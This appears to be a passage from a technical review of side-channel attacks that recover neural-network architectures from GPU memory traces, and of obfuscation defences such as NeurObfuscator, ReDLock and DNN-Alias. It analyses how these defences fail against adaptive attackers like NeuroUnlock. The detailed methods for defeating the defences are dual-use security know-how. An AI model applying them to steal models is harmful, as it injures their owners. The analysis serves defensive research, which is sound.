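| 5% | 225 | 92 | 2.80 |
| 10% | 176 | 319 | 3.24 |
| 20% | 141 | 413 | 3.43 |

The figure for a 2% budget breaks down as

DER = |207 − 64| / 64 + |93 − 128| / 128 = 2.23 + 0.27 = 2.51,

where the total comes from the unrounded terms. Nearly nine tenths of the error is in the input channels. The first 1% of extra time produced a DER of 2.05, and the next 19% added only 1.38.

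The altered layer can't have had 93 output channels, because none of the changes in this search removes any. It probably didn't have 207 input channels either, because Li and colleagues enlarged layers by at most half when they tested widening alone. If the search kept to that limit, the altered layer had at most 96 input and 192 output channels, and an attacker who read it correctly would have had a DER of at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The rest of the 2.51 would have to come from the random forests' mistakes.

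### Can the original layers survive a high error rate?

Later papers use the LER as a threshold for security. Ahmadi and colleagues write in *NeuroUnlock* that it should be close to 1 or higher to stop an attack safely, and *DNN-Alias*, also by Ahmadi and colleagues, counts anything above 1 as secure. Hu and colleagues took the measure from speech recognition, where it was designed to compare a transcript with the words actually spoken, not to judge security. It treats an extra word as an error like any other. But for someone copying a network, a list with extra layers may still be very useful, while a list with missing layers is usually worse.

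Even with an LER above 1, the attacker may have recovered every layer of the true network. The result for ResNet-18 is consistent with this. The true network has 18 layers, so at most 18 of the 44 edits can restore missing layers or correct wrong ones. At least 26 must delete extra layers. If all 44 do, the attacker has a list of 62 layers that contains the whole original sequence in the right order. An LER of 0.6 could reflect a bigger loss, because the attacker might be missing 60% of the layers.

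A defender could easily pass the test without hiding the architecture. If the defender splits each layer of an 18-layer convolutional network into four by output channels, an attacker who reads the trace perfectly finds 72 convolutions, 54 too many, so the LER is 3. That is higher than the result for ResNet-18, though the splitting slows the network much more. But the attacker can see that the convolutions come in groups of four, that each group reads the same feature map, and that the four outputs end up in one array. Merging each group into one layer gives the original architecture. The attacker doesn't need to be sure that the defender split anything, since the merged layer can compute whatever the four smaller ones did.

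Shrivastava and Sarangi reached a similar conclusion in 2024, finding that splitting and merging layers only moderately enlarged the set of architectures an attacker has to consider. Access counts and read-after-write dependencies stay visible, and an attacker would use the dependencies to regroup the pieces. The LER leaves out this information because it compares only the order and type of the layers, not their connections.

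### A defence fitted to its own attackers

A high LER can also mean that the attacker's model misreads an informative trace, as the experiments on DNN-Alias show. This tool also uses a genetic algorithm, but to make the layers' traces as alike as possible rather than to fool predictors. It does this by reducing the standard deviation of the layers' running times and memory accesses. On standard image classifiers, Ahmadi and colleagues measured an average LER of 1.8 between the attacker's reading and the original network, but only 0.1 between the altered network and the original. The tool had barely changed the architecture, so an attacker with a better model could have come close to the right answer.

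Confusion probably explains much of the ResNet-18 result too. If the 18 layers took equal time, a limit of 2% extra time overall would equal 36% of one layer's time. In the tests on single layers, each additional operation added at least about 7% to the layer's time, so the limit would allow five operations. The search can pick layers where changes add less time, but 44 operations would fit only if each added far less.

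The predictors are easy to confuse because Li and colleagues trained them only on ordinary networks. The search then tried hundreds of altered networks and selected those on which the same predictors made the largest errors. The reported error rates appear to come from these predictors too, not from a newly trained attacker. Some of the selected changes may hide the architecture from any attacker, while others may exploit a quirk of the 15 particular LSTMs used as predictors (three for ResNet-18). Averaging over several predictors helps a little, but they all have the same design and were trained on the same traces.

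A stricter test would assume that the attacker knows about the defence. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) makes this assumption for schemes that hide the weights of language models. The attacker knows the scheme's public description and parameters, but not its secret keys, and may use any extraction method. NeurObfuscator's source code is public, so an attacker could generate thousands of obfuscated networks, record their traces and train on them. *NeuroUnlock* later presented an attack based on this approach.

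An experiment on a different side channel shows how much the attacker's training can matter. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) studied an attacker who infers the class of an input image from a chip's power consumption. Their defence changes the power the chip draws by replacing each pixel value with a nearby one that has a different number of ones in binary. The attacker's original models then misclassified several of the selected test images. After the attacker retrained on altered images, however, accuracy recovered for every model design at the largest permitted change in pixel values. Etim and colleagues attribute this to the substitution rule being fixed, public and the same for every image, and they call the defence preliminary obfuscation. NeurObfuscator's changes would be harder to learn because they vary from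 network to network, but the attacker can still train on examples of them.

The tool did less well when other researchers ran it, even without an adapted attacker. For *NeuroUnlock*, Ahmadi and colleagues ran it on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti with predictors they had trained themselves. The average LER was 0.62 on 200 random networks and 0.64 on VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, and those four networks took 1.37 times as long to run. The *DNN-Alias* experiments, with budgets of 20% and 60%, imply an LER of about 0.7 for NeurObfuscator. The tool therefore failed by the pass mark used in both papers. Overfitting can't explain the gap from the original result, because the same predictors again both guided the search and measured the result in the 2022 rerun. The networks, image sizes and GPUs differed, and the original LER of 2.44 with 2% more running time may be an unusually good case.

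The LER doesn't measure whether the wrong architecture leaves an attacker worse off. In *ObfuNAS*, Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) disguised a CIFAR-10 classifier that had an accuracy of 89.63%, using NeurObfuscator's changes except those to fusion and the schedule. An attacker who extracted the disguised architecture and trained it from scratch would have had a more accurate network than the original, at 91.73%, though it would have needed more than four times as much arithmetic.

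## Does varying the compiled code or the order of execution help?

A defender can also change how the chip runs the network's layers without changing the layers themselves. The memory trace depends partly on which operations the compiler merges and how it divides each one into steps. Other defences change the execution order on every run.

### From network to device code

A developer usually describes a network as a list of layers in a framework such as PyTorch. The compiler turns the list into a graph of operations and the arrays that pass between them, then simplifies the graph. Li and colleagues used TVM, an open-source compiler that can calculate in advance anything that depends only on constants, merge calculations that give the same result, and fuse successive operations. It then picks a schedule for each remaining operation and generates code for the chip. *TVM* (2018) reports that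 the compiled networks ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as they did in frameworks that rely on hand-optimized libraries.

An operation can have a huge number of possible schedules. TVM's tuner, AutoTVM, introduced in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (2018), runs some of them on the actual chip and uses the measured times to train a model that predicts which others are worth trying. A defender can limit fusion in the graph or change the schedules.

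### Limiting fusion

Fusion reduces memory traffic. When the compiler fuses VGG-16's second convolution with the ReLU after it, the chip applies ReLU to each value before writing it to memory. Without fusion, the chip writes the convolution's 3.2 million outputs, reads them back, and writes 3.2 million new values after applying ReLU. If nothing stays in the cache, the layer's traffic doubles from 6.5 to 12.9 million values, and the trace contains two operations instead of one.

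NeurObfuscator can run batch normalization and ReLU separately from the convolution instead of merging them into it, which adds 14–15% to a layer's time. The convolution then looks smaller, because its time and memory traffic no longer include those two operations. This can mislead an attacker who estimates the layer's dimensions from those totals.

The extra operations that limited fusion exposes are real parts of the network, so they don't mislead an attacker who identifies them correctly. They may even help the attacker, since DeepSniffer starts its size estimates from the ReLUs. Limited fusion is therefore most useful against an attacker whose model was trained only on fused code.

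### Changing the tiles

A layer's data seldom fit on the chip at once, so the schedule divides them into smaller blocks called tiles. The tiles determine how often the chip fetches the same data. A chip that normally loads 16 filters at a time reads the input of VGG-16's second layer four times, for a total of 12.8 million values. If the schedule loads only 8 filters at a time, the chip reads the input eight times, for a total of 25.7 million. An attacker who relied on the access count and assumed the usual 16 filters would infer 128 output channels. But the output still fills a region of 3.2 million values, and an attacker who measured that region would get the correct number, 64.

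Li and colleagues first checked whether AutoTVM would produce varied schedules by itself. They tuned one convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials and got the same schedule each time. The tuner searches for the fastest code, so further trials change nothing once it has found it.

They then edited the schedule directly. AutoTVM had divided one dimension of the work as [−1, 4, 8, 4]. The −1 is a fixed entry for the batch of inputs, and the other three entries are the sizes of nested loops, which together cover 4 × 8 × 4 = 128 positions. Li and colleagues set one of these sizes to 1 and made the other two as close to each other as possible while keeping the product at 128. Setting the first size to 1 gives [−1, 1, 8, 16]. In the other dimension, [−1, 2, 4, 2] likewise became [−1, 1, 4, 4].

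The chip still does the same multiplications but groups them differently, which changes its running time and cache use. This version lost little speed. Another of the three versions tested used the cache poorly, and its running time and memory reads both rose sharply.

Li and colleagues also tried 100 random settings of the 13 parameters that control the schedules of two kinds of convolution. The best three settings gave a DER above 1 and increased running time by about 1%. Li and colleagues judged schedule changes the most effective way to disguise a layer's size. However, as with filter padding, an attacker who read the trace perfectly would have a DER of zero. The three settings were also selected from 100 attempts, and the random forests they were tested against had been trained on ordinary schedules.

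### Making one layer resemble another

A schedule can also imitate a particular layer. Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *NNReArch*, studied an open-source accelerator running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured, and recorded its electromagnetic emissions. Each convolution produced a repeating pattern of several spikes followed by a pause. The number of spikes in each group was

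N = C / (16b),

where C is the number of input channels, 16 is the number the chip handles at once, and b is the number of blocks into which the schedule divides the channels. A layer with 256 input channels gives 16 spikes with one block and 8 with two. An attacker who counted 8 spikes and assumed a single block would infer 128 channels.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with two layers that have filters of width 3. One has 256 input and output channels and feature maps of 14 × 14, and the other has 128 of each and feature maps of 28 × 28. Both layers need the same number of matrix operations, so suitable tiles make their bursts of activity look similar. The pauses differed, so the defender would add about 0.35 milliseconds to each pause of the 256-channel layer. Luo and colleagues report that the full defence doubled the attacker's effort and increased running time by 3.06%.

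They expect the method to extend to other side channels, but these two layers would still look different in a memory trace. The following numbers come from the layers' dimensions.

| | 256 channels, 14 × 14 | 128 channels, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix operations | 451,584 | 451,584 |
| Filter weights | 589,824 | 147,456 |
| Values in the output | 50,176 | 100,352 |

Changing the schedule doesn't change the size of the memory regions that hold a layer's weights and output, so an attacker who sees addresses can still measure them. To make the layers look alike on the memory bus, the defender would also have to pad or widen them.

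### Tuning as a defence

In a two-page conference paper, *Compilation as a Defense* (2023), Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues reported preliminary findings on whether ordinary compiler tuning confuses an attacker. They compiled three image networks and the language model RoBERTa with between 0 and 500 AutoTVM trials, ran them on an Nvidia A100 GPU, and attacked them with DeepSniffer. They measured fidelity, the similarity between the extracted and the true architecture, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical).

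After 500 tuning trials, fidelity fell by 40% for DenseNet121, an image classifier (from 0.168 to 0.101), and by 43% for YoloV4, an object detector (from 0.222 to 0.126). Unlike most defences, tuning also makes the network faster, although the tuning took 83 GPU-hours across all the models and settings.

The attack already performed poorly before any tuning, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a competent attacker would fare. Hu and colleagues developed DeepSniffer on a much older GPU, and Trawicki and colleagues don't report retraining it for the A100 or for TVM's code. The attack failed on RoBERTa whether or not they tuned the model, which they attribute to operations DeepSniffer couldn't recognize.

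The drop in fidelity is compatible with AutoTVM's determinism, because Trawicki and colleagues compared untuned code with tuned code, while Li and colleagues compared the results of three tuning runs. Tuning may produce code unfamiliar to the attacker, but an attacker can become familiar with it by tuning sample networks on the same kind of GPU. NeurObfuscator's most accurate predictors were apparently trained on networks compiled with TVM.

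A schedule chosen when the network is compiled stays the same in every run, so an attacker has to learn it only once. Trawicki and colleagues suggest recompiling the network whenever the system detects an attack, but they left this for future work. It would be hard to use against a probe that only reads traffic on the memory bus, because the system would have little to detect.

A defender could instead compile several versions of each layer in advance and pick one at random for each run, so the attacker could no longer rely on one familiar schedule. But if the versions differed only in their schedules, they would all have the same region sizes and the same read-after-write dependencies between layers.

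### Random paths through ResNet-50

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) contains an early proposal for varying the execution. The paper's attack, DeepRecon, uses cache timing rather than a memory trace. The attacker runs a program on the same machine as the victim, repeatedly clears certain library functions from the shared cache, and times how long they take to reload. A fast reload means the victim has just called the function. The attacker learns the number and order of convolutions, ReLUs and other operations, but not their dimensions.

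Hong and colleagues proposed adding layers at random places but reported no separate test of this. They required only that each added layer's output have the same dimensions as its input. To leave the network's output unchanged, the layer would also need the weights of an identity or zero-output layer.

They did test a way to unravel the shortcuts in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Let x₁ be the output of the first block, and F₂ and F₃ the calculations that the next two blocks add to their inputs. Leaving out the activation after each addition, the output of the third block is

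x₃ = x₁ + F₂(x₁) + F₃(x₁ + F₂(x₁)).

Normally the chip computes x₁ once and reuses it. In the unravelled version it computes x₁ each of the four times it appears, F₂ twice and F₃ once, for a total of seven block computations instead of three. The defender can vary their order as long as each one has its inputs ready. Hong and colleagues proposed choosing the paths at random, although their description of the tested network gives a single order.

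They unravelled only the first 3 of ResNet-50's 16 blocks and attacked the result.

| | True ResNet-50 | Extracted after unravelling |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutions | 53 | 64.8 |
| ReLUs | 49 | 57 |
| Merges of a shortcut | 16 | 20.3 |
| Total errors, out of 173 operations | – | 29 |
| Running time | 17.88 s | 24.03 s |

The extracted counts are averages. Without the defence, the attack made about 3 errors. The defence made the network 34% slower, and Hong and colleagues themselves considered the protection marginal.

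The attack seems to have recovered most of the operations that the machine ran, including the redundant ones. The four extra block computations contain 15 convolutions and 4 merges, and the attacker found about 12 more convolutions and 4 more merges than the true network has. The defence could be even weaker against an attacker who observes the memory bus. The copies of a block use the same filters, so unless the defender stored those filters several times, the attacker would see repeated reads from the same read-only addresses and could recognize the repetition. The defender would also have to stop the compiler from combining the identical calculations.

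Hong and colleagues did much better with a decoy, a tiny network that trained at the same time in a separate process. It caused between 1,282 and 2,211 errors and raised the running time to between 23.8 and 26.3 seconds. Their cache attack detects that a function was called, but not which program called it. A memory trace includes addresses, so an attacker could probably separate the two networks by following their read-after-write dependencies.

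### Shuffling within a layer

Run-time shuffling changes the order of a layer's multiplications on every run. Researchers developed it against power analysis, in which an attacker recovers a weight by comparing many recordings of the same multiplication. This works only if the multiplication happens at the same moment in each recording. A neuron with 10 weights can process them in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, and one with hundreds of weights has far too many orders to try.

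*BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the usual software method for shuffling multiplications can reveal their order. The Fisher–Yates algorithm goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. To choose it, the program divides a random number by the number of items still available and keeps the remainder. On a small processor, the time and power a division takes depend on the numbers involved. Ganesan and colleagues used this to recover every swap from a single recording, which lets an attacker put the multiplications back in order.

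Their solution is a small circuit that avoids division. It splits the items into groups, picks a group at random, and takes the next item from it. Ten items in two groups of five have only 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 possible orders, but the circuit uses 16 groups and real layers are much larger, so far more orders are possible. Across seven small models, the circuit increased running time by an average of 0.56%, compared with 101% for software shuffling. When Ganesan and colleagues attacked a shuffled digit classifier, the weights they recovered gave 11.7% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the original.

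*Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shuffling in software but replaces the division that leaked information with a method that uses additions and subtractions, and disguises the numbers with secret factors. Compared with ordinary shuffling, this adds 4% to the running time of a layer with 100 neurons and 0.49% for one with 1,000. *ShuffleV* (2025) shuffles a processor's instructions to defend against electromagnetic attacks.

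None of these designs would hide the architecture in a memory trace, because the chip does the same work in a different order. The four quantities that Shrivastava and Sarangi identified change little:

- The volume stays the same, since the chip still uses every input and weight and writes every output.
- The access count also stays the same on a chip without a cache. With a cache, a random order could force the chip to fetch some data again.
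- The write-to-read distance varies for individual values but not on average. Between VGG-16's first two layers it is normally about 3.2 million values. If both layers handled their values in random order, it would range from almost zero to 6.4 million, with the same average.
- The time hardly changes if hardware does the shuffling. Software shuffling lengthens it, by an amount that itself depends on the size of the layer.

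The boundaries between layers also remain visible, because the chip still finishes one layer before starting the next. Puškáč and colleagues could distinguish all five neurons of a tiny network's first hidden layer in the power recordings with or without shuffling, and they say their design isn't meant to hide the architecture. Ganesan and colleagues exclude attacks on memory access patterns because every memory access takes the same time on the small chips they protect. But the 2018 attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh relies on addresses, so it would work even if all accesses were equally fast.

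*Beyond TVLA* (2026) describes random delays, or jitter, as another common defence against physical measurements. In a memory trace, they would change the timing but not the addresses or volumes.

### Randomly skipping operations

Skipping some operations at random could change the volume and the access count as well, but the outputs would differ slightly. MACPruning, a 2025 defence against power analysis, does this in a network's first layer. It always processes the pixels that matter most for accuracy and skips each of the others with a set probability.

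Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues broke this defence in *Double Strike* in January 2026. The original code wasn't public, so they built their own version and measured the power consumption of a microcontroller running it. Important operations, unimportant ones that ran and unimportant ones that the chip skipped each left a recognizable pattern in the recordings. They cut out the important operations, lined them up across 50,000 recordings, and recovered 24 of the 25 important weights they targeted, compared with 3 for a standard attack on the same recordings.

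Casalino and colleagues argue that rewriting the code so that important and unimportant operations look identical wouldn't solve the problem as long as the attacker can tell whether an operation ran. The important operations are the ones that run every time. If the chip skips an unimportant operation half the time, the chance that it runs in all of 20 successive recordings is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

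This attack also uses physical measurements, and it assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture and wants the weights. But the same comparison could be used against a defence that inserted different dummy layers in each run, because only the real layers would appear in every trace.

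## Can an attacker learn to undo the rewriting?

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker had trained only on ordinary networks. In 2022, Ahmadi and colleagues introduced NeuroUnlock, an attack that trains on examples made with NeurObfuscator and learns to reverse the tool's changes. In the same paper they proposed ReDLock, a defence against this attack, and they followed it with DNN-Alias in 2023.

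### Translating one list of layers into another

NeuroUnlock treats the problem as translation. A program that translates French into English learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. In NeuroUnlock, each pair is two lists of layers that compute the same function, one for the altered network and one for the original.

The attacker needs privileged access to the GPU that runs the victim network, the network's inputs and outputs, a public set of training images, and the obfuscation tool. Ahmadi and colleagues recorded the traces with Nvidia's profiler, which gives the cycles, memory traffic and cache performance of every operation. Their attacker therefore sees more than a probe on the memory bus would pick up. The attack works like this:

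1. The attacker generates 5,000 random networks for CIFAR-10-sized images, each with 4 to 12 convolutional layers and 1 to 4 fully connected ones, and runs them on the GPU. Their traces serve to train five LSTMs, whose predictions the attacker averages.
2. The attacker generates another 2,000 random networks and alters them with the tool. NeurObfuscator's search needs imitation attackers, and the LSTMs from step 1 fill that role.
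3. The LSTMs extract a list of layers from the trace of each altered network.
4. The attacker trains a translator on four fifths of the pairs and tests it on the rest.
5. To attack a victim, the attacker extracts a list of layers from its trace and runs the list through the translator.

The translator treats each layer as a word made up of the layer type, the numbers of input and output channels, the filter width, the stride and the padding. VGG-16's first layer would be "conv2d 3 64 3 1 1". Suppose a network has three convolutions, and the tool splits the middle one in two by output channels and puts an identity layer after it. The translator should turn the left column into the right one.

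| Altered network | Original network |
|---|---|
| conv2d 3 64 3 1 1 | conv2d 3 64 3 1 1 |
| conv2d 64 64 3 1 1 | conv2d 64 128 3 1 1 |
| conv2d 64 64 3 1 1 | |
| conv2d 128 128 1 1 0 | |
| conv2d 128 256 3 1 1 | conv2d 128 256 3 1 1 |

An attacker who read the altered trace perfectly would find two extra layers, giving an LER of 2/3. But the channel numbers reveal both changes. The second and third layers each write 64 channels and the fourth reads 128, so the chip must have joined their outputs. The fourth layer has filters of width 1 and as many output channels as input channels, which is typical of an inserted identity layer.

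The translator has to learn rules like these from the examples, although a person could write them by hand. It consists of an encoder, which reads the altered list, and a decoder, which writes the original list one piece at a time. Both are LSTMs with two layers and an internal state of 500 values. To help with long lists, the translator uses attention: before writing each piece, the decoder receives a weighted average of the encoder's states, with the most weight on the parts of the altered list most relevant to that piece. The input can be up to 500 pieces long, or about 80 layers.

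Ahmadi and colleagues say in one passage that the altered list in each training pair is what the LSTMs extracted from the trace, and in another that it comes from the altered network's own source file. A translator trained on source files learns only to undo the tool's changes, but one trained on the LSTMs' output can also learn to correct the LSTMs' usual mistakes.

### How much the translator recovered

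On 200 random networks altered with NeurObfuscator, the LSTMs alone had an average LER of 0.62, and the translator reduced it to 0.20. On VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.31. In a ten-layer network, these rates would mean two or three wrong layers instead of six. The translator's lists for the four standard networks were much closer to the originals than to the altered versions, against which their LER was about 0.7. Ahmadi and colleagues also trained a network with one of the recovered architectures, and its accuracy was close to the original's.

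The translator probably did worse on the standard networks because it had learned from random ones. Ahmadi and colleagues chose the number of output channels for each random convolution from seven sizes. If all seven were equally likely, a convolution would keep the same number of channels only about one time in seven. Identity layers and zero-output layers always keep it, so in a random network a layer with equal numbers of input and output channels is more likely to be fake. But many genuine layers in standard networks also have equal numbers, including half of the eight convolutions in VGG-11 and 16 of the 19 on the main path of ResNet-20. An attacker could correct for this by training on networks that resemble the ones people use.

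Ahmadi and colleagues also assumed that the attacker recovers every layer's dimensions perfectly. They justified this by citing an accuracy of around 98% for DeepSniffer's estimates, though they noted that the accuracy depends on the hardware. The assumption favors the attack, since the channel numbers are some of the translator's best clues. DeepSniffer carries sizes over from one layer to the next, so an error in the list of layers can also make the neighbouring layers' sizes wrong.

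The experiment covered only NeurObfuscator's changes to the sequence of layers. It left out the changes that disguise a layer's size, such as widening and altered schedules, which Li and colleagues had found effective. A defender who used both kinds of change would give the translator misleading channel numbers. The attacker could respond by including networks changed in both ways in the training pairs, but no one appears to have tested how well this works.

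In another respect, the experiment probably understates the danger. The lists contain the type and size of each layer but not the connections between layers. An attacker who sees memory addresses could use those connections to regroup the pieces of a split layer.

Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the attack's success to NeurObfuscator's changes being deterministic. The tool isn't strictly deterministic, because its genetic algorithm starts from random candidates and can give different results for the same network. But the set of permitted changes stays the same, and the search consistently selects those that increase the LSTMs' errors and add little running time. A translator can learn these patterns without being able to predict the result of any single run.

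### Replacing the search with coin flips

ReDLock gives each layer three independent 1/2 chances: of being split, of being deepened, and of having a zero-output layer added. A layer therefore has a 1/8 chance of staying unchanged. The details of each change are also random. The tool produces 20 versions of the network, runs the LSTM attack on each, and keeps the version with the highest LER. It doesn't take running time into account, so its networks are slower than NeurObfuscator's.

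| Defence | Networks | LER of the LSTMs alone | LER after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 200 random | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| NeurObfuscator | 4 standard | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| ReDLock | 200 random | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| ReDLock | 4 standard | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The translator helped much less against ReDLock. The average LER after translation was 0.60 on the random networks, compared with 0.20 for NeurObfuscator (3.0 times as high), and 0.64 on the standard networks, compared with 0.31 (2.06 times as high). Ahmadi and colleagues report a 2.16-times improvement over NeurObfuscator, which they describe as a comparison of average differences on the standard networks. Their figure may differ from 2.06 because it is the average of four separate ratios, which needn't equal the ratio of the averages.

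Whatever the right multiple is, ReDLock doesn't meet the paper's own standard of an LER close to 1 or higher. Its LER is 0.74 before the translation and 0.60 to 0.64 afterwards, yet Ahmadi and colleagues list it as resilient to NeuroUnlock.

The LER of 0.74 is also surprisingly low for so many changes. The coin flips give each layer 1.5 changes on average, and every change adds at least one layer, so an attacker who read the trace perfectly would find about two and a half times as many layers as the original has, for an LER of about 1.5. Pooling layers and others that the tool leaves alone would lower this somewhat. Either the LSTMs missed many of the added layers, or the list of true layers also includes operations such as batch normalization, which would make the LER's denominator larger. If the LSTMs missed them, a better extractor would have a higher LER at this stage but would give the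 translator a more accurate list.

It isn't clear whether the translator was trained on enough ReDLock networks to learn that tool's changes. Ahmadi and colleagues tested it on 200 random networks for each defence, out of 2,000 they generated. The remaining 1,600 may have been split evenly between NeurObfuscator and ReDLock, which would leave only 800 training examples of each. But they don't say whether they trained one translator on the mixture, trained two separate ones, or reused the one trained on NeurObfuscator. If they reused it, the result would show only that an attack trained on NeurObfuscator doesn't transfer to ReDLock.

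### What secret choices can hide

Ahmadi and colleagues argue that a machine-learning model can't learn ReDLock's changes because they follow no pattern. But the tool is public, including the three kinds of change and their probabilities, so only the outcomes of its random choices are secret. A ten-layer network has at least 8¹⁰ possible outcomes, or about a billion. All of them start from the same original architecture, which is what the attacker wants, so the attacker doesn't have to find out which one occurred.

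The coin flips protect the architecture only if different originals could have produced the same altered network. A simplified example shows how much uncertainty this can leave. Suppose a network contains a row of identical-looking convolutions, and the defender adds an identity layer after each one with a probability of one half. The added layers look just like the real ones, and the attacker counts six layers in all. If the original had k of them, the defender must have added 6 − k, which happens with probability

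P(6 | k) = C(k, 6 − k) / 2ᵏ,

where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m layers out of k. The right-hand column assumes that the attacker initially considers three, four, five and six layers equally likely.

| Layers in the original | Chance that the defender ends up with six | Probability after the attacker counts six |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 19% |
| 4 | 3/8 | 56% |
| 5 | 5/32 | 23% |
| 6 | 1/64 | 2% |

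The attacker's best guess is four genuine layers, which is right more than half the time and off by more than one layer only 2% of the time. Its expected LER is 0.12, compared with 0.51 for an attacker who assumes all six layers are genuine. Randomization still gives some protection, because no amount of training would let the attacker determine the true number with certainty. But most of the apparent protection disappears once the attacker knows the probabilities.

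Releasing several versions of the network helps the attacker. If the attacker obtains a second version made with fresh coin flips and counts five layers in it, the original can't have had six layers, and the probability that it had four rises to 64%.

ReDLock's changes are more varied than those in the example, so its LER of 0.60 might partly reflect real uncertainty. But the translator may also have had too few training examples, since random changes take more examples to learn. Producing more takes little computation because ReDLock tries only 20 versions of each network, while NeurObfuscator's search, as Li and colleagues ran it, tries 320. With the same number of trials, an attacker could generate 16 times as many training pairs for ReDLock as for NeurObfuscator.

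Shrivastava and Sarangi apply Kerckhoffs's principle, from cryptography, to defences of this kind. The principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except the key. They point out that a malicious insider could leak any constant built into the hardware, and they make the random parameters of their own defence part of a key that the owner can change. The coin flips in ReDLock could also serve as a key, but a key offers little protection if the attacker can work out the original structure without it.

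Experiments on other kinds of obfuscation suggest the same weakness. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, the 2026 paper on hidden weights, describes an attack called Collapse that uses several obfuscated versions of the same weights. It matches their columns, then reconstructs the secret transformations. Collapse succeeded at each stage in tests on the language model BERT-Base. Against one extended scheme, however, the attacker's copy was on average no more accurate than a copy made without the obfuscated weights. Secret choices can therefore resist a particular attack, although the paper limits this finding to the version of Collapse it tested.

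An attacker who has the altered network doesn't need training pairs. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) is about people who rewrite a stolen network to destroy the owner's hidden mark. Its recovery method, CANON, runs a few test inputs through the network and looks for channels whose values are always proportional to each other. It then removes the redundancy and corrects the layers that read those channels. This would undo widening by copying, since a copied channel matches its source. An observer of the memory bus can't make this comparison if the owner encrypts the values.

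Etim and colleagues tested an attacker who raised one model's accuracy from 45.5% to 56.5% by retraining on altered images, and they recommend random or input-dependent changes instead of their fixed rule. That rule also harmed the defender more than the attacker. Even at the smallest permitted change in pixel values, the accuracy of a VGG-19 classifier fell from 72.4% to 28.5%. Function-preserving changes don't reduce accuracy, so the limit on randomizing them is the extra running time.

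### Making the layers look alike

An LSTM can recognize layers because each kind leaves a characteristic trace. In an unprotected network, for example, the early convolutions take many cycles and the final fully connected layers take few. Ahmadi and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could not tell the layers apart if their traces overlapped. Their tool, DNN-Alias, uses the same three changes as ReDLock but chooses them to even out the traces, for instance by splitting the largest convolutions.

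For each quantity in the trace, such as cycles, memory reads or memory writes, the tool computes the standard deviation

s = √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1) ),

where N is the number of kernels, xᵢ the value for kernel i and x̄ the average over all kernels. It adds up the standard deviations and looks for the set of changes that makes the total as small as possible within the latency budget. The quantities have different units, so the one with the largest numbers counts most.

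The genetic search is as large as NeurObfuscator's and also measures every candidate on the GPU. But it doesn't need imitation attackers, so it can't select changes that merely exploit the quirks of particular LSTMs.

The printed formula for the score has a flaw. It multiplies the total spread by the squared distance from the budget:

F = (Σ s) × ((T − (1 + B)T*) / T*)²,

where T is the altered network's running time, T* the original's and B the budget. A lower score is better. With a budget of 20%, a network that runs exactly 20% slower scores zero however uneven its layers are. Suppose it has a total spread of 80,000, and another candidate has a spread of 10,000 and runs 10% slower than the original. The second candidate scores 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so the search would prefer the uneven network. The program that Ahmadi and colleagues ran may have used a different formula, since their pseudocode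 refers only to a scaling by latency and budget.

In their ResNet-20 example, the standard deviation of the cycles fell by 32%, from 80,320.6 to 54,447.6, which is far from making the layers look the same.

### What the spread leaves out

How well an attacker can tell layers apart depends on how far apart the layers are compared with the random variation between measurements, so a smaller spread doesn't by itself limit the attacker. Suppose two kinds of layer are equally common, their average running times differ by d, and measurements are normally distributed around these averages with standard deviation σ. An attacker who assigns each layer to the nearer average is right with probability Φ(d / 2σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If d is 10σ, the attacker is almost never wrong. If the defender reduces d by 32%, to 6.8σ, the attacker is still right with probability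 Φ(3.4), or 99.97% of the time.

The formula also measures each quantity separately. Two kinds of layer could have the same range of reads and the same range of writes but different ratios of reads to writes. DeepSniffer uses such ratios, as well as the order of the layers, which does not affect a standard deviation.

The total variation distance V between the trace distributions of the two kinds of layer limits how accurately any classifier can distinguish them. V is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. When both kinds are equally likely and the attacker has no other information, no classifier can be right more than (1 + V)/2 of the time, which is 60% for V = 0.2. To use this as a guarantee, a defender would have to estimate V for whole sequences of layers and include everything the attacker can see. DNN-Alias doesn't attempt this, so its security rests on how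 particular attacks perform.

### Testing DNN-Alias

The ordinary LSTM attack performed badly against the rewriting. On the four standard networks, the average LER rose from 0.05 without protection to 1.7 with a 20% latency budget and 1.96 with a 60% budget. On 700 random networks with a 20% budget, the LER ranged from 0.3 to 3.5, so some of them had very little protection. A defender could measure the LER before releasing a network and run the search again if it was too low.

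After NeuroUnlock, DNN-Alias had an average LER of 0.9 on the standard networks, about three times NeurObfuscator's 0.31. The introduction to the DNN-Alias paper gives 1.1, and only this higher figure meets the paper's threshold of 1. By either figure, the translator's output was about as inaccurate as an empty list.

But this was probably the wrong attack to use. NeuroUnlock's threat model assumes the attacker has the obfuscation tool, while DNN-Alias's does not. Ahmadi and colleagues don't mention retraining the translator on DNN-Alias networks. If they reused the one they had trained on NeurObfuscator's changes, it was trained to reverse different changes from the ones DNN-Alias makes.

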